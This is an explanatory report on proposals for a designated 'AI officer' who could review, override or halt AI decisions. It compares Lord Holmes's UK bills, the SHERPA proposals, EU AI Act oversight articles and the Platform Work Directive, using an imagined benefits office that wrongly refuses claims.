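# AI officers: proposals for a trained official who can review and override AI decisions

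## What would an AI officer do?

An AI officer is a named person in an organisation with formal duties over its use of artificial intelligence (AI), but nobody has settled what those duties are. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a bill that Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced in the UK House of Lords in November 2023 would have made every business using AI designate an "AI Officer" to ensure that the use was safe, ethical and unbiased. A few months later, TechRadar's *White House demands all government agencies must appoint an AI officer* used the same title for the chief AI officers of US federal agencies, who are senior executives. *Humans in the Loop* (2025), from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the capital's councils, describes a more modest role, in which councils pick a member of staff in a particular service to check an AI system's output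 and correct or approve it.

An imaginary benefits office shows how much these jobs differ. An AI system there screens 2,000 claims a day. It compares what each claimant has declared with tax and wage records, then recommends that the office pay the claim, refuse it or ask for more documents. Caseworkers act on the recommendation. But the system has a fault. Some employers pay early when payday falls on a weekend, and if two wage payments land in the same month, the system treats the claimant as earning double. Each day it recommends refusing 30 eligible people.

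A caseworker who spots the mistake can override the recommendation, which means setting it aside in that one case, and pay the claim. That helps one person out of 30, but it doesn't change the system, which will make the same error about 30 more people tomorrow. To prevent that, somebody has to change how the software counts wages, take early-paid claimants out of the screening, or switch the system off. Caseworkers rarely have the power to do any of these.

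Something close to this happened in the UK in 2025, with a data-matching scheme rather than an AI system. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, used travel records to find Child Benefit claimants who had left the country. Its 2024 pilot also checked payroll tax data. When HMRC rolled the scheme out, it dropped that check from the early stages and froze payments to thousands of people who had never moved abroad, including residents of Northern Ireland who had flown home through airports in the Republic, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. The National Audit Office (NAO), the public spending watchdog, gave a somewhat lower count of the mistakes in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* (2026), reporting that by April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59% of the 23,794 suspended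 claims as eligible, or about 14,000. Staff could restore those payments one family at a time, but ending the error required a decision about the scheme itself. HMRC's head told MPs that it had brought the employment checks back, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

### Outputs, recommendations and decisions

An AI output is whatever the system produces from the information it receives. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples. In the benefits office, an estimated 83% chance of overpayment would be a prediction. The word "Refuse", shown to a caseworker who then decides, would be a recommendation. If the software stopped the payments by itself, that would be an automated decision.

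The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains which automated actions count as decisions in its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ADM is automated decision-making, and the UK GDPR is the country's main data protection law). A system makes a decision when it weighs up someone's personal information and reaches a conclusion about them. A till that accepts only certain payment cards does not, because the business chose the cards in advance and the till merely applies that rule. The law adds safeguards when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and is made without meaningful human involvement. One of the ICO's examples is a system that works out whether someone is entitled to a benefit, and how much they should receive.

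Whether the benefits office's decisions are automated therefore depends partly on its staff. If they click "refuse" whenever the screen suggests it, the decision is automated in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is still in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The ICO considers human involvement meaningful only if the person can actually change the outcome, has the training to understand the system's logic and limits, and takes into account the data behind the decision.

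Some AI outputs matter a good deal even though they aren't decisions. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for closer review. The department promises that its staff will always make the decisions on those cases, according to *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026). But being selected is itself a burden. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, says only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so most people reviewed had nothing wrong with their payments. If an AI officer's duties covered only "decisions", the choice of whom to investigate could fall outside the job.

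The deployer is the organisation that uses a system, and the developer is the one that built it (the AI Act's nearest term is "provider"). In this example the benefits office is the deployer and a software company is the developer, though a large department might be both. An officer at the benefits office can restrict the system or stop using it, but probably can't retrain it. For that, the office needs the company's cooperation or a contract that requires the company to help.

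### Four tasks under one title

People who call for an AI officer may have any of four tasks in mind.

The most familiar is case review, in which a person examines individual outputs and overrides the bad ones. At the benefits office, this requires knowledge of benefit rules and the patience to read a payslip. Each claim takes minutes, and the reviewer has authority only over that claim. Reviewers can't always use even that authority. When Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, client advisers had the formal power to change a person's category. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade them from using it because they feared scrutiny from above.

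A deployment decision determines whether to put a whole system into use, for which claims, and when to restrict, suspend or withdraw it. Whoever makes it has to read test results, question the developer's assertions and know enough law to see where a refusal could be unlawful. The work takes days or weeks per system. It also brings the officer into conflict with senior colleagues who may already have paid for the system.

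An AI officer's role would depend greatly on whether the officer could veto decisions or only advise on them. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. An AI officer with a duty to advise but no veto would be in much the same position, except that the organisation would employ the officer.

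Monitoring a system in use is different again, because it depends on totals rather than individual decisions. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and claimants from outside the UK. A caseworker looking at one flagged claim might notice nothing odd, because the pattern only appears when somebody counts flags by group. The person monitoring therefore needs to know statistics, have access to the system's records and have a way to make managers act on the results, but can do the job well without ever deciding a claim.

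The last task is answering for failures. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead* (2026) sets out the principle that there must always be a human who can control the process, explain why something happened and respond to residents directly. Explaining a refusal to a claimant requires a clear account of one case, while reporting to a regulator requires a history of the system, including who approved it and what they knew at the time. Answering for a failure can also mean losing a job or paying a fine. This requires no skill, so it is tempting to hand this part to whoever is nearest. LOTI doubts that it is fair to hold frontline staff liable for checking AI systems, and the EDPS warns against using overseers as scapegoats when the real causes are bad design or impossible workloads.

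*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a hospital might divide these tasks for an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the report on a particular patient, while a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients. A governance committee can limit the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead can suspend it for the conditions where it is failing and report the problem to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues call the radiologist's work real-time oversight. They use "systemic oversight" for work that leads to a redesign or a retrained model, and add a compliance layer for people who enforce laws and contracts. One person may fill several of these roles, though nobody in the example fills them all.

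*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets four conditions for an overseer to reliably reduce a risk, and they help explain why the work is split. The overseer must have an action available that would avert the risk (causal power), know that the risk exists and which action would help (epistemic access), be capable of carrying out that action (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). In the case of the wages fault, the caseworker has seen the payslips, knows exactly what is wrong and wants it fixed, but has no causal power over the software. The director could have the system switched off this afternoon but has never seen a payslip. At best, an AI officer would bring the caseworker's knowledge and the director's power together.

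### Before, during and after

The timing of a review changes what it can achieve. A person can approve each output before it takes effect, watch the system while it runs and step in when something looks wrong, or review outputs afterwards. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists the three usual labels for human oversight. Usage varies, but roughly, a "human in the loop" approves each case, a "human on the loop" supervises and can interrupt, and a "human in command" decides whether and how the organisation uses the system.

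Approval beforehand helps someone waiting on rent money far more than correction six weeks later. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, since the operator can still intervene before the output takes effect. The ICO is stricter about what counts, and treats a decision as not "solely automated" only if a human is involved before the organisation applies it to the person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement.

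Checking afterwards takes less work and can find faults, but slowly. Suppose an officer pulls 50 of the 2,000 claims at random each evening. The wages fault affects 30 claims a day, or 1.5%, so a sample of 50 will contain none of them on nearly half of all days. Over a five-day week, the chance of missing every one falls to about 2%, but by then the fault will have led to 150 refusals if caseworkers have followed the recommendations. These figures assume that the officer recognises the error on sight. Sampling also doesn't help people outside the sample unless someone goes back to look for them.

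Later review is still useful. An officer who finds the fault on Friday can have it fixed by Monday and reopen the 150 claims, which one caseworker could not have done by approving claims carefully. To do this, the officer needs authority over both the system and past decisions, and must have kept records good enough to find the people affected.

### Why one person, and why perhaps not

The main argument for a single named post is that responsibility for an AI system tends to be spread across many people. At the benefits office, the software company built the system, the IT department installed it, the lawyers approved the contract, a manager set the targets and a caseworker pressed "refuse". Each can sincerely say that another is responsible. Gaube and colleagues insist that organisations must explicitly assign oversight to people they have trained. Even naming people may not be enough if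 their roles overlap. When they applied their approach to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that it would be unclear which of the two was responsible.

A related argument is that most people involved with the system have some reason to keep it running, and nobody has the job of saying no. The buyer wants the purchase to look wise, the manager wants a shorter queue, and the caseworker wants to get through the day's files. A named officer would at least give the caseworker someone to tell about the wages fault who has a reason to care.

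Both arguments establish a need for clear duties, but neither shows that one person should hold them. When clients ask who should be responsible for AI, Ropes & Gray tells them it "shouldn't be one individual". At a minimum, the firm would involve compliance, technology, product, HR and legal teams, with people on the legal team who know privacy, intellectual property, antitrust and commercial law. The EDPS, drawing on work by the legal scholar Johann Laux, suggests collective decision-making because several people can offset one another's biases, though it grants that a group is not necessarily more competent.

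The number of claims is also a problem. An officer who personally reviewed all 2,000 in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each. A defender of the post can reply that finance directors don't inspect every invoice either, but set up the controls, look at the exceptions and can stop a payment. That seems right, but it changes the proposal, because caseworkers would still do nearly all the overriding. The officer's value would depend on whether he or she heard about the wages fault and what he or she could do about it.

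## Who has proposed AI officers, and what would they have required?

Proposals for an AI officer go back at least to 2013. In their book *Big Data*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, an Oxford professor of internet governance, and the journalist Kenneth Cukier called for a profession of "algorithmists", experts in computer science, mathematics and statistics who would review the predictions organisations make from large datasets. Some would work outside the organisation, like auditors, and examine a firm's models when a court or regulator required it. Others would work inside, vet analyses before they went live and be the first contact for people who felt a prediction had harmed them. As a precedent for having an employee police the employer, they pointed to Germany, where firms above a certain size had long had to appoint an in-house data protection representative. They didn't ask for a law but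 expected demand to create algorithmists, much as it had created accountants, and hoped this would head off heavier regulation.

SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of AI, wanted the law to provide for an "AI Ethics Officer", who would understand both the technology and human rights and would advise on developing and using AI systems. It made this recommendation to the European Commission, Parliament and Council while they were preparing AI legislation. SHERPA was concerned that no single role was responsible for ethics across all the organisations that build or use AI, which could let bad practices develop. It modelled the officer on the data protection officer (DPO), the independent adviser whom EU law already requires many organisations to appoint. The law could require an ethics officer in high-risk cases and encourage one elsewhere, and an organisation could give the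 duties to someone in a similar post, such as its DPO.

SHERPA wanted the officer to be independent enough to speak out about possible harm, as a DPO or an in-house lawyer can. It did not propose giving the officer power to override an output or halt a system. It recognised that the officer could become a powerless "lame duck", and proposed to prevent this by making the definition, mandate and limits of the role very clear. Clarity would not fully solve the problem, because an officer with a clear mandate only to advise would still have no more power than Ofqual's advisory group did.

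SHERPA's two criteria for success were that organisations had people in the post and that the law defined it. Both could be met without an organisation changing any of its decisions about AI.

### Lord Holmes starts with finance

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has done the most to promote the idea in the UK Parliament. Before his 2023 bill, he tried to add an AI officer to legislation on financial services. He describes the attempt in City AM's *What we were able to change with the Financial Services and Markets* and says he tabled similar AI amendments to an earlier financial services bill.

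Holmes's 2023 amendment would have made the government require every financial services company that used AI to designate an AI officer. The officer would have been responsible for ensuring that the company used AI in a safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory way, and that the data was unbiased. The amendment included no exceptions, so an officer at an insurer would have been responsible for bias in every dataset, including any that the insurer had bought from another company and couldn't properly inspect.

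At an earlier stage, a minister had objected that it would be odd to have such an officer in finance without considering the rest of the economy. Holmes responded by asking the Treasury to work with other departments on putting an AI-responsible officer on the board of every company. The government rejected the amendment. In the reply that Holmes quotes, the minister discussed a recent White Paper, a discussion paper from the financial regulators and the coming summit on AI safety, but not the officer.

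### Clause 4

Holmes's next attempt covered the whole economy. It was a private member's bill, meaning he introduced it without the government's backing. The bill, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, has nine clauses. Clause 1 would create an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and find gaps between them, and clause 4 deals with "AI responsible officers".

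Clause 4 would have required the Secretary of State to make regulations under which any business that develops, deploys or uses AI must designate an AI officer. The Secretary of State would first have had to consult the AI Authority, which didn't yet exist, and the clause set no deadline for the regulations. Once they were in force, the officer would have had to ensure that the business used AI safely, ethically and without bias or discrimination. The officer would also have had to ensure that the business's data was unbiased, but now only "so far as reasonably practicable".

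Holmes did not soften the first duty in the same way, and the bill doesn't define "unbiased". Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for an engineering job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the required degree. Software that picks out exactly the people with the degree will shortlist 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To make the rates equal, the firm would have to reject some qualified men or shortlist some women without the degree. People disagree in good faith about whether the accurate software is biased, and an officer with a legal duty to "ensure" unbiased use would need to know whether it is biased under the law.

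Holmes's clause would also have added to section 414C of the Companies Act 2006, which sets out the contents of a company's strategic report. A quoted company would have had to describe how it developed or used AI, and give the name and activities of its AI officer. The subsection he chose to amend doesn't apply to private companies, so a private recruitment firm would have needed an officer without having to publish anything about the officer's work. At a quoted company, publicity might have helped the officer a little, since investors would notice if the name changed every year, but it would also have made the officer easier to blame.

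Clause 4 let the Secretary of State amend both the officer's duties and the reporting requirement after consultation. A government could have used this power to strengthen the officer's position or to reduce the job to filling in an annual form. The new regulations would have stayed in force unless either House voted to annul them, except where they created offences or imposed fees or fines. Regulations under the earlier finance amendment would have needed the approval of both Houses. Clause 8 also allowed for fines, but did not specify whether the business or the officer would pay them.

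### A duty without a power

Clause 4 gives the officer no express power to override an output or stop a system, which would matter most when the officer and the business disagree. In 2018 Amazon dropped a recruitment tool that had penalised CVs mentioning "women's" activities, a case Holmes (2025) uses to argue for the bill in *AI 8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*. A recruitment firm's AI officer might find the same pattern in its software and ask the managing director to suspend it. If the director refused because the firm had 4,000 applications to get through by Friday, the officer would still have a legal duty to ensure non-discriminatory use but could only try to persuade the director.

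The clause would oblige a business only to have an officer, not to do what the officer asks. Holmes could reply that a duty to ensure something implies the authority to do it, and a well-run firm would probably give that authority to the person the law holds responsible. But the firms that most need an officer are not the well-run ones. Of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, the officer in this example meets the ones about knowledge and intention but lacks causal power. The regulations might have supplied that power, but Parliament would have had to pass the bill without knowing whether they would.

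Clause 4 also lacks the qualification standards and the independence requirement that SHERPA proposed. A firm could comply by appointing a newly hired graduate, or the sales director who bought the software.

Clause 4 applies to businesses, so it probably wouldn't reach the benefits office, which is part of government. Holmes's own report fits this reading. He lists clause 4 among the parts of the bill that could help a job seeker rejected by automated shortlisting. For a claimant whose Universal Credit has stopped, he relies instead on the general principles in clause 2 and on a separate bill from Lord Clement-Jones about automated decisions by public authorities. So an AI officer would probably have had no role in some of the most worrying cases in the report, such as the 200,000 housing benefit claimants whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for possible fraud or error, according to an investigation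 by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

Holmes notes in the same report that the Better Hiring Institute, which publishes guidance on recruitment, also recommends that organisations have a chief AI officer. He treats this as consistent with his bill, although someone far more junior would satisfy clause 4.

### A role, not a person

When the Lords debated the bill at second reading on 22 March 2024, Holmes anticipated complaints about cost. According to Hansard, the official record, he asked peers to think of the officer "not as a person but as a role". A start-up wouldn't need to assign someone to the job full-time, but somebody would have to do it, and the requirement would be subject to the bill's principle of proportionality.

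Under that principle, in clause 2, any burden in respect of AI should be proportionate to its benefits, taking into account the type of product or service, the risk to consumers and others, whether the cost is proportionate to that risk, and whether the burden helps the UK compete internationally. This gives small firms limited protection, because clause 2 requires the AI Authority to "have regard" to the principles, but the Secretary of State would write the rules on AI officers. The authority could advise restraint when consulted. Clause 4 itself has no exemption for small businesses or low-risk uses.

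A lettings agency with three staff who use a chatbot to draft replies to tenants would need an AI officer under the bill, because its definition of AI includes generative AI, the kind of system that writes text. On Holmes's reading, one of the three would take on the role and it would cost very little, but it's hard to see what the tenants would gain. For the same clause to have a serious effect at a bank, the officer there would need time, training and authority, and the regulations would have had to distinguish between the two businesses. SHERPA's restriction to high-risk cases would have exempted the lettings agency.

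### The replies in the Lords

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's rights online, called herself a fan of the bill and singled out the officers, an issue she had raised several times. She said the head of a professional body for privacy specialists had told her that people doing this work would need common standards. Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, also listed the officers among the bill's merits.

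Lord Kirkhope, who had helped to shape the EU's data protection rules, argued that every algorithm released must have a clearly identifiable human or corporate entity behind it. He supported the bill, but his formula suggests an objection to clause 4, which is that a company that already answers for its algorithms may not need to name an individual as well. Probably the best reply is that a company's liability matters after the harm, when the claimant or job applicant has found a lawyer. An officer is supposed to look for the problem beforehand, which a company can do only through somebody whose job it is.

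Much of the opposition concerned the AI Authority. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told Holmes that she couldn't support his bill because she disagreed with the idea of one. She feared that extensive rules would entrench the market power of the largest technology companies. Lord Ranger doubted that any single authority could manage the technology, and thought this one would need vast resources to carry out its duties under the bill. Neither is a strong argument against AI officers, because Holmes could have removed the authority and kept clause 4 with only a small change to the list of people the minister must consult.

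The government objected to the officers directly. Viscount Camrose, the minister, accepted that developers of the most capable AI systems might eventually need binding rules on accountability. But he said it would be "too soon" to require AI-responsible officers, even for those systems, until the government understood more about the risks and which remedies work. For most uses of AI, he added, the requirement could quickly become a burden out of proportion to the risk.

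The second half of Camrose's answer is stronger than the first. A universal requirement would cover the lettings agency, and Holmes's assurances about proportionality had no firm basis in clause 4. But this is a reason to limit the requirement to high-risk uses, not to reject it entirely. Holmes had already challenged the objection that it was too soon, asking what the government would learn in the next 12 months. Camrose was right that nobody had shown that AI officers work. However, waiting would not produce that evidence unless some organisations appointed officers and somebody measured the results, and he didn't propose a trial.

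He also discussed the officers mainly in connection with developers of highly capable systems, but most of the businesses covered by clause 4 would be deployers. An officer at a recruitment firm, for example, has little to do with frontier AI research, and the risk that the firm's software discriminates was already well known in 2024.

### From the first bill to the second

The two main parties disagreed at the bill's third reading in May 2024, according to extracts in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. Lord Leong, for Labour, supported the bill's principles and promised that a Labour government would urgently introduce binding regulation. Camrose again preferred to wait for the right moment and then legislate against specific risks. The bill went to the Commons, where the general election ended it.

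After Labour won the election, the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, included a line about requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Some 20 months later there was still no bill, as Holmes complained in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). A law about the most powerful models might not have affected the recruitment firm anyway.

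Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26* lists a first reading, which is a formality without debate, and no later stage. Private members' bills lapse if Parliament hasn't passed them by the end of the session. Parliament is now in its 2026–27 session, so the second bill has almost certainly lapsed.

Holmes has continued his campaign, but AI officers have become less prominent in it. In February 2026, in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, he summarised the bill on a single page for other parliamentarians. He listed the AI Authority, the statutory principles, the rules on transparency, labelling, auditing and copyright, and public engagement, but left out the officers. His Computer Weekly article doesn't mention them either. It describes an independent regulator as one of the bill's key provisions and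 cites a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in which 89% of people supported one. A regulator is easier to explain in a page, and may also be easier to defend because it doesn't require every firm with a chatbot to appoint someone.

### Parliament's human rights committee asks for a regulator

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry that began in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence.

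Part of the committee's reasoning counts against relying on officers at deployers. It found that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power and fewer resources, and which aren't in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wanted whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. Clause 4 did apply to developers, but in most businesses it would have added another duty for the organisation using the system.

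The wages fault at the benefits office illustrates this difficulty. If the software company sold the same product to ten other offices, ten other officers would each have to discover the fault, restrict the system and argue with the supplier. The regulator that the committee has in mind could act for all of them. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, it would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, block a launch and order a system off the market if the risks were unacceptable. This would give a public body outside the organisation the powers to stop a system that are missing from clause 4.

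The committee was also sceptical about current human oversight. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports its argument that a "human in the loop" should not count if the person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the AI's output. The committee wants ministers to use their existing powers under the UK GDPR to make clear that a person's mere presence isn't meaningful involvement. This test is for people who review individual decisions, but it is also a fair test for an AI officer. The officer in clause 4 might not pass it, because the clause gives the officer no right to information from the developer and no protection from the managing director.

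An officer could make up for some of a regulator's weaknesses. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn in *AI & Human Rights*, a commentary from the law firm Brabners, that one regulator for every sector might lack specialist knowledge of how each uses AI and could impose the same rules on all of them. A regulator also wouldn't see the daily work, so it might test the benefits software thoroughly before release and still miss the wages fault, which the caseworkers would see first.

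The committee's other recommendations would also help an officer. It wants developers to give deployers enough information to carry out their own checks, and it wants everyone in the supply chain, including the deployer, to have a duty of due diligence. Whether or not the law creates the post of AI officer, somebody at the benefits office would have to read the developer's documents, do those checks and keep a record of them, which is a large part of an AI officer's job.

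Not everyone agreed that a new law was needed. The ICO told the inquiry that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq. In the government's noncommittal first response, a spokesperson spoke of opportunities and risks and praised the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, accused the government of lacking urgency and argued that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving industry means noticing the growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

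Ludlam and colleagues said the government should reply by 14 November 2026. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence, reports in its update *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments. The UK therefore has neither the AI officer that Holmes proposed nor the regulator that the committee wants.

### The four officer proposals compared

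None of the four proposals sets aside money for the post. The implication is that the organisation that appoints the officer would pay for it.

| Proposal | Who must appoint | Duties | Training and independence | Power to override or stop | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house algorithmist (2013) | Nobody; market demand would create the profession | Vet analyses before use; hear complaints | Technical expertise; impartiality | Checks analyses before they go live; no statutory power | The employer |
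| SHERPA's AI Ethics Officer | Developers and users of AI in high-risk cases; encouraged elsewhere | Advise on AI; oversee compliance with ethics and human rights | Both, with qualification standards still to be set | None stated | Not stated; by implication the organisation |
| Holmes's finance amendment (2023) | Financial services companies that use AI | Ensure safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory use, and unbiased data | Neither | None stated | Not stated; by implication the company |
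| Clause 4 of Holmes's bill (2023, reintroduced 2025) | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | As in the amendment, but the duty on data applies only as far as reasonably practicable | Neither, though regulations could add them | None stated, though regulations could add one | Not stated; by implication the business |

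## Which laws already give someone the power to override an AI decision?

Some existing laws require organisations to give someone the power to set aside an automated decision, but let them choose who. That person may be a junior caseworker with no say over the system as a whole. Holmes's clause 4, by contrast, would have created an officer with no express power to override anything.

### The AI Act

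The main oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software that public authorities use to decide who can have a benefit, as in the benefits office, and software that employers use to allocate tasks or end contracts, as in a delivery company that manages its couriers by algorithm. The Act doesn't bind British public authorities, so we'll assume for now that the benefits office is in Dublin.

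Article 14 is mostly a rule about design. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar means. The provider must enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it is open to dispute how much a cheap screening tool must explain.

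Article 26, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires a deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act sets no qualification or minimum hours of training, but the requirement for authority could matter. The Polish client advisers had the power to override on paper, but a regulator could fairly say that managers who forbade them to use it had denied them the necessary authority.

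At the Dublin office, the caseworker who notices two wage payments in one month could override the refusal, as before. The system would also need a stop button, but the Act doesn't specify which staff may press it. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so the office could let every caseworker override decisions on individual claims but allow only the director to press the button. Caseworkers who know about the fault would then still be unable to stop the system.

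Under another part of Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. This helps a little, because the office can't keep using the system once the caseworker's report reaches someone senior. But the report may not get that far, and neither article protects an overseer whose manager thinks they override the system too often.

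Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a false match can do the most damage, if they consider two checks disproportionate. The rule wouldn't apply if the benefits office compared a claimant's selfie with her passport, because the Act treats verifying a claimed identity separately.

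None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems like the one at the benefits office, but the EU postponed them less than a week beforehand through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply to benefits and employment systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, a caseworker's power to override comes from the office's own procedures or from another law.

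### The Platform Work Directive

The existing law closest to the AI officer proposals is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, but it covers only companies that organise people's work through an app (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), about 43 million people in the EU work this way, and companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire them, assign their tasks, set their pay and fire them.

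Article 10 requires these companies to oversee the effects of decisions that automated systems take or support, and to employ enough people to do so effectively. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority they need, "including for overriding automated decisions". They also "enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing their job. Clause 4 of Holmes's bill did not include the power to override decisions or this protection.

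The directive also covers cases where management listens to the officer but does nothing. At least every two years, the company must evaluate how its automated decisions affect the people who work for it, and must involve the workers' representatives. If the evaluation or the day-to-day oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination, or shows that decisions have infringed someone's rights, the company must do what is necessary to prevent a repeat. That may mean changing the system or ceasing to use it. The overseers can't switch off the system themselves, but the company is legally required to act on these findings. It must also send information on the evaluation to the workers' representatives, which makes a bad result harder to hide.

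A courier's phone might show her standing still for 40 minutes on each of three evenings because she was waiting outside a slow kitchen. If the software wrongly classifies this as avoiding work and recommends closing her account, the directive requires a human to make the decision. If the company closes the account, it must give her written reasons by the day the closure takes effect and provide a contact person she can discuss them with. If she asks for a review, the company must reply in writing within two weeks.

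She may still have trouble getting her account back. The company must correct a decision that infringed her rights, or compensate her if correction is impossible, but a decision can be mistaken without infringing any right. The deadline for correcting a decision can also pass before the deadline for replying to her. The company has two weeks from her request to reply, but must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it. If it closes her account on 1 March and she asks for a review on 12 March, the correction is due by 15 March and the reply by 26 March, so the company could already be in breach if it takes the full two weeks to reply.

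The rule that a human being must close the account is also weaker than it sounds. The directive requires the overseers and the contact person to have competence, training and authority, but sets no such standard for whoever makes the decision, so a supervisor who clicks "confirm" 200 times a day could satisfy the rule. The contact person needs enough authority to discuss and clarify the decision, but may not have the authority to reverse it.

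The overseers' protection also has a gap. If a courier shows facts suggesting that the company dismissed her for using her rights under the directive, the company must generally prove that it had another reason. This rule covers people who perform platform work, but not the office staff who oversee the algorithm. Unless national law helps, an overseer who loses her job after overriding many account closures will have to prove that the overrides were the reason.

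Unlike the AI Act, the directive applies to automated systems whether or not they count as AI or high-risk. Its oversight rules also protect self-employed people, but its right to a review excludes those who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation on online platforms. Fines for breaching the rules on automated management can reach the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

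### Which countries have adopted it

An EU directive works mainly through national laws, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The Hungarian news site 444, citing the same EUobserver count, identifies the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (*Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had partly implemented the directive.

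Including Lithuania in the count is a little generous. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) listed only the other three in late November. Lithuania's changes apply from January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*, and it won't fine breaches until 2028, according to tv3.lt's *Pavežėjams ir kurjeriams*.

Estonia adopted only the minimum the directive requires after lobbying by platforms such as Bolt and Wolt, according to ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers*. Unions had wanted more. The Estonian law requires a human to decide on account closures and gives a platform 14 days to answer a request for review, by reversing the error or paying compensation. Even the minimum matters a lot for an AI officer, because Article 10 requires governments to give overseers the power to override decisions and protection from dismissal. The Italian government's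 draft legislation of July 2026 covered employees, self-employed workers and some workers in between, according to Pala (2026), in *Italy publishes draft legislation implementing the EU Platform Work Directive*.

Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The Commission can also take them to court, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistleblowers. A fine may push Germany to act, but until the directive becomes national law, a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a private company to get her account reopened.

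Stawiska also reports that unions worry some governments plan to use the directive as an occasion to weaken their existing labour laws. Under its terms, the directive is not a valid ground for doing so.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

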